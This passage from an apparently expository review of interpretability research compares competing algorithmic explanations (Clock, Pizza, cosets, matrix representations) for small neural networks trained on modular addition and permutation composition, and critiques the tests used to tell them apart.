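The researcher also has to know which components are spare. Sun and Toneva reply that this doesn't require finding the smallest circuit, because existing methods can identify, with little computation, individual components whose removal leaves behaviour unchanged. But removing several of these components together may still change behaviour, for example if two are backups for each other. Automatic searches can also return different circuits for the same computation, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, so a component outside one valid circuit may belong to another. Altering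 that component could change the steps the network takes without changing its answers, and the altered network would then not use the same algorithm.

Unlike the tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, Congruity compares networks only on the inputs the researcher supplies, so it could miss mechanisms that are active only on other inputs.

### What a low score can't show

The null hypothesis in Sun and Toneva's test is that two networks have different explanations. A sufficiently high score rejects the null and supports a shared explanation. A low score only fails to reject the null, which could also happen because there were too few comparisons or they were too noisy.

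Someone who wants to show that two networks use different algorithms needs the opposite null hypothesis, that they share one. They would measure Congruity for many pairs of networks known to share an algorithm, then check whether the score for their two networks is lower than almost all of those scores. The permutation study comes close to this, because its 100 networks per solution vary widely in size and weights. Nobody has a comparable collection for pretrained models.

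He and colleagues set a demanding standard for such tests, in which a certificate may assert a false claim with at most a fixed probability, whatever the true mechanism is. A certificate of difference would therefore have to give few false alarms for every pair of networks that share an algorithm, including two Clocks with different circles. Congruity would score the two Clocks 0 every time if the variants were made only by altering spare components.

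## Are Clock and Pizza two algorithms or one?

Two papers challenge the division into Clock and Pizza. Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all networks trained on modular addition follow one abstract template. In the other paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a more specific claim, that transformers with constant attention and transformers with learned attention compute the same thing in their first layer of neurons. A trained network that multiplied its inputs in the attention layer, as the Clock does, would count against the specific claim but still fit the template.

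### Adding with approximate remainders

McCracken and colleagues call their template the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem splits a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, so the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine any number from 0 to 11. To add 7 and 10 modulo 12, one can add their remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. Their remainders modulo 3 are 1 and 1, which add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Their remainders modulo 4 are 3 and 2, which add to 1 modulo 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 5, the only number on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder.

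A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on one of the network's circles. For example, when p = 11, 7 + 9 gives 5. On the circle with k = 1, neighbouring numbers differ by 1, and the numbers less than a quarter turn from 5 are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. On the circle with k = 3, neighbours differ by 4, and the numbers less than a quarter turn from 5 are 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9, so 5 is the only number in both sets.

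A network can get the same effect by adding cosines. Adding the second circle to the first raises the logit of the answer 5 from 1 to 2 and lowers the next-highest logit from 0.84 to 0.70.

The template's building block is the simple neuron. Before the ReLU, it computes

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t)),

where s and t are the values of a and b that excite it most, and w = 2πk/p as before. Its output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(w(c − s − t)), so it most strongly supports the answer s + t. To compare neurons with different k, McCracken and colleagues relabel the inputs in the order in which they appear on the circle, a step they call remapping. For p = 11 and k = 3, the order is 0, 4, 8, 1, 5 and so on. After remapping, neurons from a published Clock, a published Pizza and a network without attention all showed a single smooth wave.

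McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons respond only on approximate cosets. The theorem excludes little, because an approximate coset can have any length. They acknowledge in an appendix that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. The evidence for the template must therefore come from the neurons of trained networks.

### How many circles does a network need?

The template also includes an estimate of how many circles are enough. Suppose a network adds cosines of equal strength from m circles with random frequencies. The correct logit should then beat every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

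m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

With ρ = 1/2 and δ = 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln p, or five circles for both p = 59 and p = 113. The proof uses approximations that McCracken and colleagues call a heuristic, but the estimate is about right for trained networks. Nanda and colleagues' network had five circles for p = 113, and most of Yip and colleagues' 151 networks had three to five for p = 59. McCracken and colleagues also found that the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli up to 4,013 in transformers and 4,999 in networks without attention.

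The estimate can't help distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because it starts from logits of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) and applies however a network produces them.

The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also loose. A remainder modulo 3 can't determine a number from 0 to 11 by itself, whereas a single circle determines the answer when p is prime, because it puts every number at a different point. More circles only widen the margin between the correct answer and the others. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that single-circle solutions exist, though networks rarely learn them.

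Evidence is mixed on whether networks favour frequencies that give exact cosets when such frequencies exist. For p = 66 (2 × 3 × 11), every architecture favoured them. For p = 91 (7 × 13), networks without attention did not, across 100,000 random seeds.

### The disc and the torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ask what a whole group of simple neurons with the same frequency represents. They write the input to neuron i as cos(wa + φᵢ) + cos(wb + ψᵢ), where the phases φᵢ and ψᵢ determine which values of a and b excite it most. If the two phases are equal, the expression becomes

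cos φᵢ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φᵢ · (sin wa + sin wb).

Every neuron in the group is then a weighted sum of the same two numbers, the coordinates of E_a + E_b. That vector is twice the Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs of inputs it fills a disc. If the phases differ from neuron to neuron, the group needs the four numbers cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These describe a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b.

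The theorem assumes that the neurons are simple, that the phases for a and b have the same distribution, and that the pairs (φᵢ, ψᵢ) are spread over an area. Taken literally, the last condition rules out the disc, because equal phases put all the pairs on a line. But the proof of the disc case only requires the phases to vary continuously.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that the Clock's angle sum can't occur under these assumptions. The assumption of simple neurons alone excludes it, because each simple neuron adds a function of a to a function of b, while cos w(a + b) requires products of the two. The theorem is therefore evidence against the Clock only if trained networks have simple neurons.

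The table shows how the three possible first-layer representations would differ in ideal networks. The gradient symmetricity and variance entries are calculated from the formulas.

| Representation | What the group of neurons holds | Principal components | Length depends on a − b | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc (Pizza) | E_a + E_b | two, 50% of variance each | yes | 1 |
| Torus | E_a and E_b separately | four, 25% each | no | 0 |
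| Circle (Clock) | (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)) | two, 50% each | no | 0 |

A network with a torus in its first layer can produce exactly the Clock's logits, without any multiplication before the ReLU. If the two phases take all values independently, the neurons' average contribution to the logit for c is

average of ReLU[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)] · cos(wc + φ + ψ) = (4/(3π²)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

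The constant is about 0.135. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) obtained the same value for one neuron's expected contribution to the correct answer. Unlike the Pizza's formula, the result has no factor that depends on a − b.

This probably explains why the logits were Clock-like in Zhong and colleagues' network that received the two embeddings side by side, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks of that design.

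The gradient-symmetry test also can't distinguish a torus from a Clock. In a torus network with many neurons, the gradients with respect to E_a and E_b are the same vector rotated by different angles, wa and wb. Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), as for an ideal Clock, and it averages to 0. A low score therefore shows that a network isn't simply adding the embeddings, but not that it multiplies them before the ReLU. Distance irrelevance can't separate the two either. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) had a distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990, far above the cut-off of 0.6 for a Pizza, but scores that high are consistent with either a torus or a Clock.

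### What the published Clock contains

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' original networks, Model A (the Pizza) and Model B (the Clock). They applied principal component analysis to the inputs of the neurons for one frequency in each network (k = 17 in Model A and k = 21 in Model B). In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance.

That percentage alone doesn't distinguish a disc from a circle, since an ideal Clock would also have two components. The plots are more informative, because the points filled a disc in both networks. In both, the group's total activity was also highest where a = b and fell as the inputs moved apart, whereas in an ideal Clock it would not depend on a − b.

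The 99% figure limits how far each neuron's two phases can differ. If the neurons are simple, equally strong and evenly spread around the circle, the first two components explain a share (1 + R)/2 of the variance, where R is the average of cos(φᵢ − ψᵢ). (This formula isn't in the paper.) A share of 99% means R is 0.98, so the phases typically differ by about 11°, less than two places on a circle of 59 numbers. In networks that received the embeddings side by side, the first four components each explained about 25%, as expected for unrelated phases.

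### Phases and holes in larger samples

To test whether these two networks were typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many networks of four designs with p = 59. Two designs were transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention, and either added the embeddings or concatenated them. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. If the neuron's two phases are equal, this pair has a = b after remapping.

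The neurons of both transformers clustered around the line a = b, while those of the side-by-side networks were spread widely. The researchers compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples that is near zero when they come from the same distribution. The table gives this distance for the neurons' preferred inputs, along with results for Zhong and colleagues' two measures. Its numbers are comparable only within a column.

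| Designs compared | Preferred inputs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Learned attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

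The two kinds of transformer had by far the most similar phases. Their phases were nearly the same, but the difference was still statistically significant.

The paper is unclear about the sample size. Its main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four designs, but two appendices state that the researchers trained 703 of each, or 2,812 in total. The larger total is more likely, because the appendices are more explicit and 703 doesn't divide evenly by four.

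The paper also gives two conflicting sets of distances. For the two transformers, a figure caption gives 0.0237 using preferred inputs and 0.0181 using each neuron's centre of activity, while an appendix table gives 0.0338 and 0.0210. The table supposedly describes the distributions in the figure, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The two transformers are the closest pair in both sets.

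The researchers also computed the Betti numbers of the representations, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in a shape. These are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. In 100 networks of each design at each of three depths, the first layer was mostly a disc in both transformers and in the networks that add embeddings, and a torus in the side-by-side networks. Later layers moved towards a circle.

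A first-layer disc is evidence against the Clock, whose angle sum would form a circle, but the method can miss small holes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues give this as the reason some logits appeared as discs where they expected circles. They checked some of those cases by hand, but a first-layer ring with a small hole could also be mistaken for a disc. Betti numbers also don't show where each input pair lies on the disc, so the claim that both transformers add the embeddings also depends on the component plots and the phases.

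### Running the old measures again

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity in each network, computing the latter over all 59³ triples instead of a random sample. Networks that add embeddings were at one extreme of both measures, and networks that place them side by side were at the other. Transformers with learned attention covered a wide range in between and overlapped with those with constant attention, so neither measure always distinguished the two.

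Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude from this that the two transformers are very close under all metrics. Their results support this for distance irrelevance but not for gradient symmetricity, where the distance is 0.775, which they label a "very strong difference" in their own table. The overlap also doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues, who had found a learned-attention transformer with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. If learned attention sometimes leads to a Pizza, the two designs should overlap even if Clocks exist.

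The same results create a problem for the argument that transformers form the vector-addition disc. On both measures, both kinds of transformer were far from the networks that simply add the embeddings. According to one table's caption, this means the transformers "are not performing vector addition", which contradicts the paper's main claim. But a large discrepancy means only that two sets of scores overlap little. If one design scored about 0.999 and another about 0.98, with little variation in either, the discrepancy could be large even though both networks were essentially adding embeddings. Each design's average scores would be more useful here than the distances.

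### Does any trained network form the angle sum?

Under learned attention, some neurons perform part of the Clock's computation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report in an appendix that a few first-layer neurons combine the usual sum of waves in a and b with a wave in a + b. Computing the wave in a + b requires multiplication. They describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak for every neuron to learn such a wave. Their main text says the Clock doesn't occur naturally in practice, which may be true of the full algorithm, but one of its steps sometimes does occur.

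A small product term could still matter, even if it accounts for only 1% of a group's variance. On a scale where the midpoint lies between 0 and 1 from the centre, such a term would have a length of about 0.07. For the most nearly opposite inputs with p = 59, the midpoint is only 0.027 from the centre. The product term would therefore be the larger of the two just where the Pizza has most difficulty. (These lengths are calculated from the formulas.)

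McCracken and colleagues tested more directly whether networks need such terms. In transformers with each kind of attention, they replaced the input to every first-layer neuron with the best-fitting sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Deeper layers could still contain waves in a + b. In a large share of the combinations of learning rate and weight penalty they tested, all ten networks trained with those settings kept 100% accuracy. For those networks, multiplication in the attention layer wasn't necessary for correct answers, though it may still have increased their confidence.

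A network can work without it by approximating Yip and colleagues' integral. The integral's doubled output phase is the simple neuron's output rule when the two input phases are equal. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. For 82% of the circles in those 100 networks, the errors in approximating the integrals were below 10%.

Yip and colleagues found that waves at twice the main frequency gave their main network Clock-like logits. These waves could do the same in Model B, although they studied only constant attention.

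Yip and colleagues' work also suggests a different reading of Nanda and colleagues' evidence for the Clock. A ReLU can create products of sines and cosines from a plain sum, so finding these products in activations after the ReLU doesn't show that the multiplication happens in the attention layer.

Model B's gradient symmetricity of 33% remains hard to explain. In the group with k = 21, the phases are too close together and any product terms too small to produce such a low score by themselves. The published plot covers only one of Model B's frequencies, so the others may behave differently. Or its attention weights may respond to embedding changes that no real input causes. The gradient measures such changes, but plots of the 3,481 real input pairs can't show them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues don't test either possibility.

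Simple neurons are also not universal. Swaroop trained ReLU networks without attention or learned embeddings, with p = 97 and 256 hidden neurons. Their input weights followed near-square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, instead of smooth sines. Networks of the same width built from ideal waves reached 98.5% accuracy with square input waves and 97.9% with cosines.

The trained networks' frequencies were spread almost evenly from 1 to 48. McCracken and colleagues had already found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use about p/2 frequencies, so only the shape of the waves contradicts their model. The neurons in Swaroop's networks still add a function of a to a function of b, so they don't form the Clock's angle sum before the ReLU either.

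On present evidence, networks labelled Clocks mostly start by adding embeddings, as the Pizza does, and learned attention sometimes contributes a little multiplication. The best argument for Zhong and colleagues' distinction is that, after circle isolation, only Model A failed on pairs of nearly opposite inputs. Removing only the product terms from Model B, isolating its circles again, and checking whether it failed on those pairs would settle the question.

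### One template or the same steps?

No such experiment could decide whether the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is the right description, because the template covers the disc, the torus and the angle sum. McCracken and colleagues write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features, and they compare these circuits to programs that follow the same search procedure but store their data differently. In an appendix, they place the template at Marr's computational level rather than his algorithmic level. The template has some algorithmic content, since a network that memorised every sum in a table would not fit it. But it doesn't specify how a network gets from two points on a circle to their sum, which is the step where the Clock and the Pizza differ.

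Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also use a broad description in their conclusion. They count the side-by-side networks as part of the same universal solution, because the disc is a linear projection of the torus and both lead to the same circle of answers. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* claims that networks converge on one algorithmic and geometric solution across architectures.

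But if an algorithm includes its intermediate quantities, the disc and the torus belong to different algorithms. The torus represents a and b separately, while the disc maps (a, b) and (b, a) to the same point. The map from the torus to the circle of answers is modular addition written in coordinates. Any accurate network with circular embeddings computes that map in some way, so two networks can share it and still use different steps.

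A broad description can still be useful. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* uses the torus-to-circle map to predict that efficient adversarial attacks, which are small input changes chosen to cause errors, will target the frequencies a network uses. Its experiments confirmed this. The template is detailed enough for this prediction, which doesn't depend on whether the network forms a disc.

We need the finer description to predict which sums a network gets wrong when only one circle remains, because a disc fails on nearly opposite inputs but a torus or an angle sum does not.

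## Can one set of networks support two different algorithmic descriptions?

Two research teams trained the same kind of network to compose permutations (work out the combined effect of two rearrangements), but described it by different algorithms. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks multiply matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) copied their set-up and concluded that the networks compare cosets, which are classes of permutations with something in common. Unlike in the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza, neither team suggested that some of the networks use one algorithm and the rest use the other.

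### Permutations, cosets and matrices

Let 231 stand for the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The composition of permutations a and b, written ab, applies b first and then a. For example, suppose a = 213, which swaps 1 and 2, and b = 132, which swaps 2 and 3. Since b leaves 1 alone and a sends it to 2, ab sends 1 to 2. Working out the other items the same way gives ab = 231. The opposite order gives ba = 312, so order matters, unlike in addition.

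The six permutations of three items form a group. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element (here 123) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p. A subgroup is a group inside a larger one, such as 123 and 213, the two permutations that keep 3 in place. Composing every element of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. Applying 231 after 123 and 213 gives {231, 321}, the two permutations that send 3 to 1. Applying 231 before them gives {231, 132}, the two that send 2 to 3.

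Mathematicians also write group elements as matrices. Let P(a) be a grid with a 1 in row i and column j if a sends j to i, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying these matrices matches composing the permutations:

P(213) · P(132) = [0 1 0; 1 0 0; 0 0 1] · [1 0 0; 0 0 1; 0 1 0] = [0 0 1; 1 0 0; 0 1 0] = P(231)

An assignment of matrices with this property is a representation of the group, called a matrix representation here to distinguish it from a layer's representation. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones. P can be split, because all its matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle, with one corner for each item. For five items, the same step gives the 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation. The sign representation assigns the number 1 to permutations made of an even number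 of swaps and −1 to the others.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm has three steps, where ρ(a) is the matrix for a in some irreducible representation:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

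The trace is largest when c = ab. When the matrices are P, the trace counts the items that c and ab send to the same place. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm is the Clock.

Their main network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and composed pairs of the 120 permutations of five items. The traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. The researchers could recover the standard matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden activations with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. Deleting the directions that carry these matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing uniformly. Deleting the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

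### Comparing cosets

In Stander and colleagues' algorithm, a typical neuron tests whether ab sends some item j to some item i. It does so exactly when b sends j to the item that a sends to i. The network can check this without multiplying matrices:

1. The neuron receives one number that depends only on which item a sends to i, and subtracts another that depends only on where b sends j. Stander and colleagues' example uses the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the five items. The two numbers cancel if ab sends j to i.
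2. The ReLU passes on positive differences. A second neuron with the signs reversed catches negative ones, so both are silent only if the numbers cancel.
3. When either neuron fires, the output weights favour the answers that don't send j to i over those that do.

Every wrong answer sends some item to a different place than ab does, so some neuron counts against it. The permutations a that send the same item to i form a coset, as do the permutations b that send j to the same place. Each input's contribution to the neuron should therefore be constant within such cosets. Similar reasoning applies to other subgroups. Both accounts agree about the sign, which is a 1 × 1 matrix and also shows whether a permutation is in the subgroup of even permutations or its other coset.

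Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. For each neuron, they searched all subgroups (156 for five items, 1,455 for six) for the one whose cosets best accounted for the neuron's inputs. Most neurons were nearly constant within cosets. When they deleted the neurons that failed even a loose version of this test, 126 of the 128 five-item networks kept the same accuracy, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%.

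### Evidence that fits both accounts

The coset algorithm computes whether ab sends j to i for every i and j. Arranged in a grid, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, these results are exactly the matrix P(ab). Finding ρ(ab) in the hidden layer therefore doesn't show that the network multiplied ρ(a) by ρ(b). If each pair of coset neurons were always either exactly off or on at a fixed strength, the logits would also match the representation account, because counting the values of j that c and ab send to the same place gives the trace. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between shared cosets and traces.

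The accounts do differ about individual neurons. In the representation account, a neuron's input can be any weighted sum of matrix entries, and most such sums aren't constant within cosets. For example, the trace of the standard matrix reaches its maximum only at the identity permutation, so it can't be constant on a coset that contains the identity and any other permutation. Stander and colleagues found that the output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons tied only to related subgroups, which often use the same matrix representation.

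They also changed the networks to test the coset algorithm. For example, the algorithm depends on whether the two contributions cancel, so reversing the sign of one should ruin the network's accuracy, while reversing both should not. The results matched the predictions. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are 0 alone and the whole group, so the coset account can't apply. (The approximate cosets proposed for modular addition are a looser notion.) The table shows mean accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

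| Change | Permutations of five items | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the sign of either contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.7% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.9% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83% |

The absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had counted this as evidence against the matrix multiplication account, which doesn't predict it, but the effect isn't specific to cosets. These tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supports it only weakly.

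### A combined account

Wu and colleagues found both reported properties in every network they trained on permutations of five items. Each neuron drew on one irreducible representation, and its inputs were constant within cosets. They proved that a function with both properties must come from what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of points that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. The corners of the equilateral triangle are a ρ-set for three items. For five items, the standard representation rearranges five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

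They also identified what each earlier account left out. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues didn't say which values the neurons assign to cosets, although a poor choice could make a neuron nearly inactive when it should fire. Stander and colleagues also constrained the output weights only loosely and ignored the output bias, which was large in practice. Cosets also don't explain why a neuron uses just one irreducible representation. For instance, adding 10 to all five values in Stander and colleagues' example would leave them constant within cosets but add a second representation, the one in which every matrix is the number 1.

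In the combined account, a complete circuit has neurons for every pair (i, j), and all of them use the same list of values v. Written with the matrices P, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every answer, the logit for c is

Q(a, b, c) = −Σ_j ReLU[v(a⁻¹(c(j))) − v(b(j))],

where a⁻¹(i) is the item that a sends to i. Substituting k = b(j) gives

Q(a, b, c) = −Σ_k ReLU[v(π(k)) − v(k)], with π = a⁻¹cb⁻¹.

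If c = ab, then π changes nothing and the logit is 0. Otherwise, if the values are all different, π moves some item to a higher value, so the logit is negative. The table compares this with the trace for a = 213 and b = 132, using v = (1, 0, −1). These figures are calculated from the formulas and aren't in the papers.

| Answer c | 123 | 132 | 213 | 231 | 312 | 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
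| Trace | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined account | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Both rows give the correct answer, 231, but they rank the wrong answers differently. The formula also explains the absolute-value test. The differences v(π(k)) − v(k) always add up to zero, so using absolute values doubles every logit, which lowers the loss of a network that is already accurate.

The combined account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues' work. Across 50 random seeds, networks learned the standard representation far more often than another called sign-standard, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices. A complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons for the standard representation, whose smallest ρ-set has 5 points, but 10² = 100 for sign-standard, whose smallest ρ-set has 10.

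The original disagreement is therefore no reason to believe that the networks use two algorithms. Nobody had found one group of networks that multiplied matrices and another that compared cosets. Different descriptions could apply to the same weights, just as two algorithms fitted Méloux and colleagues' XOR network.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues scored explanations by how much accuracy they could prove with them. For each network, a program takes the weights and the explanation and does the following:

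1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates a lower limit on the idealised network's margin, the gap between the correct answer's logit and the next highest.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much of that margin the real network could lose because its weights differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin exceeds the possible loss. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

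If the margin is 10 and the possible loss is 6, the answer is certainly correct. If the possible loss is 12, the pair doesn't count toward the bound, even if the network gets it right. So a false explanation can produce a low bound, but never one above the true accuracy.

Running the network on all 14,400 input pairs would give its exact accuracy without any explanation, so the proof also has to be cheaper than that. In the combined account the logits depend only on π, so the idealised network has the same margin for every pair, and checking one pair is enough. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items and obtained these averages:

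| Method | Proven accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Combined account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Combined account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The proven accuracy averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. It was at least 95% for 45 of the 100. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the combined account. In some, the values v differed between neurons, and these networks also tended to have higher losses and larger weights. In others, neurons for some pairs (i, j) were missing. For the even permutations of five items, 78% of networks departed from the account.

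### What the score leaves open

The combined account scores higher than the coset account, but a bound of 0% doesn't show that the coset account is false. The program uses the worst case for everything an explanation leaves unspecified, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. Someone else might prove a higher bound from the same explanation. Wu and colleagues report no separate score for the representation account, which doesn't specify the hidden layer's calculation.

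A difference in scores between two networks doesn't show a difference in algorithm either. The 45 networks that departed from the combined account still had neurons that drew on single representations and were constant within cosets. They might use another algorithm or an imperfect version of the same one.

Even a high score can't be used to decide which description is better. The idealised network in the combined account compares cosets by computing weighted sums of matrix entries, so either description, once fully specified, leads to the same idealised weights and the same score. The score also can't be used to decide how much proven accuracy to give up for a faster proof. It doesn't measure confidence either, and Wu and colleagues tried and failed to prove useful limits on the loss.

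### Other groups

Later work has found cosets in networks trained on dihedral groups, the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. McCracken, Wei and colleagues, in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, report that neurons' inputs concentrate on exact or approximate cosets. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* (2026) describes the same algorithm in networks with and without attention. Groups of neurons each narrow the answer to a class of elements, and the logits combine the results. Chughtai and colleagues had used matrix representations to explain networks trained on two dihedral groups, so this task also has two descriptions. They may be compatible, since a neuron can fit both.

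Theoretical work has tended to describe these networks in terms of matrices. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that networks trained to compose the elements of a finite group learn its irreducible representations through gradient descent. This helps explain why neurons use those representations, but it doesn't favour matrix multiplication over the combined account, because neurons use them in both accounts.

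## Did the architecture or the training produce the difference?

Zhong and colleagues designed their two main networks differently, giving Model A constant attention and Model B learned attention. Such a difference can lead training to produce a different algorithm, in which case a change in a test score reflects a real difference between the algorithms. But it can also change the score directly, whatever the network has learned, and then the score is not evidence about algorithms. Training choices, such as the optimiser or the penalty on large weights, raise the same problem.

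### What constant attention forces

Constant attention would guarantee equal gradients if it passed on only the sum E_a + E_b, but the skip connection adds a copy of the second number's vector. Zhong and colleagues write out the calculation in an appendix. If x₁ and x₂ are the vectors for the two numbers, the hidden neurons receive

y = x₂ + V(x₁ + x₂),

where V is a matrix that combines the weights of the attention heads. Let g be the gradient of a logit with respect to y. The gradient with respect to the first embedding is then Vᵀg, and the gradient with respect to the second is Vᵀg + g. (This calculation and the next two aren't in the paper.)

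Because of the extra g, constant attention doesn't force the gradients to be equal. For example, V could copy the sum into coordinates that the embeddings don't use. The neurons would receive x₂ in one set of coordinates and x₁ + x₂ in another, so they could recover x₁ by subtraction. They could then compute anything that a network with side-by-side embeddings can compute, and gradient symmetricity could be close to 0.

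Model A's score of 99.37% therefore reflects what it learned. If Vᵀg is perpendicular to g, it has to be about nine times as long as g to give that score, so the attention layer's output would have to be much larger than the skip connection's copy. If Vᵀg and g point the same way, the score is 1 whatever their lengths. For example, gradients of 2g and 3g would score 1 even though the logit is more sensitive to the second number. But Zhong and colleagues' plots of individual gradients suggest that Model A's two gradients were also nearly equal in size.

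Even so, the score adds little to what we would expect from the design. A low score would require neurons to learn different phases for a and b, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that constant attention makes this harder. The score also doesn't show how the later layers compute the answer from the sum.

Zhong and colleagues repeated their experiments with an equals sign after the two numbers, and in this variant the score at constant attention is uninformative. If the network gives its answer at the last position, as in the main experiments, the skip connection there carries the equals sign's vector, which is the same for every input. In a one-layer network, both gradients are then exactly Vᵀg, so the score is 1 even before training.

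Architecture can also affect distance irrelevance. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of attention-free network that add the embeddings, one with a single ReLU layer and one with two. Both have a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1 by construction, but they gave what the paper calls radically different results, and distance irrelevance was generally lower with two layers. Neither kind can multiply the inputs in an attention layer, so a difference in distance irrelevance doesn't necessarily mean that one network multiplies and the other adds.

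### Turning attention on gradually

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained networks between the two designs. If M is the matrix of learned attention weights and J is a matrix of ones, a network with attention rate α uses

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

For example, learned attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.95 and 0.55 at α = 0.5. Both become 1 at α = 0, but at any higher α the attention still depends partly on the inputs. A network can amplify that part with larger parameters and use other heads to cancel the constant part, so it can still compute the products that a Clock needs. The experiment therefore tests which solution training favours more than which solutions are possible. However, weight decay penalises large parameters by continually shrinking them during training, and this alone would favour the Pizza at low α.

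Zhong and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, each with attention rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

- One-layer transformers of width 128.
- One-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 512.
- Transformers of width 128 with two to four layers.

At a fixed width, networks with low attention rates mostly scored as Pizzas, and those with high rates scored as Clocks. The attention rate at which Clocks replaced Pizzas rose with width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention, because each attention weight is still a single number while the vectors it multiplies get longer.

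Zhong and colleagues describe the boundary between Clock and Pizza as almost linear in attention rate and width. They sorted the networks by whether gradient symmetricity exceeded 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6, then drew the boundary with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. An ordinary logistic regression on two variables always gives a straight boundary, so only the scatter of points around the line can show whether the true boundary is straight. The cut-offs also split a gradual change into two classes, although Zhong and colleagues take the gradual change as a sign that some networks are hybrids.

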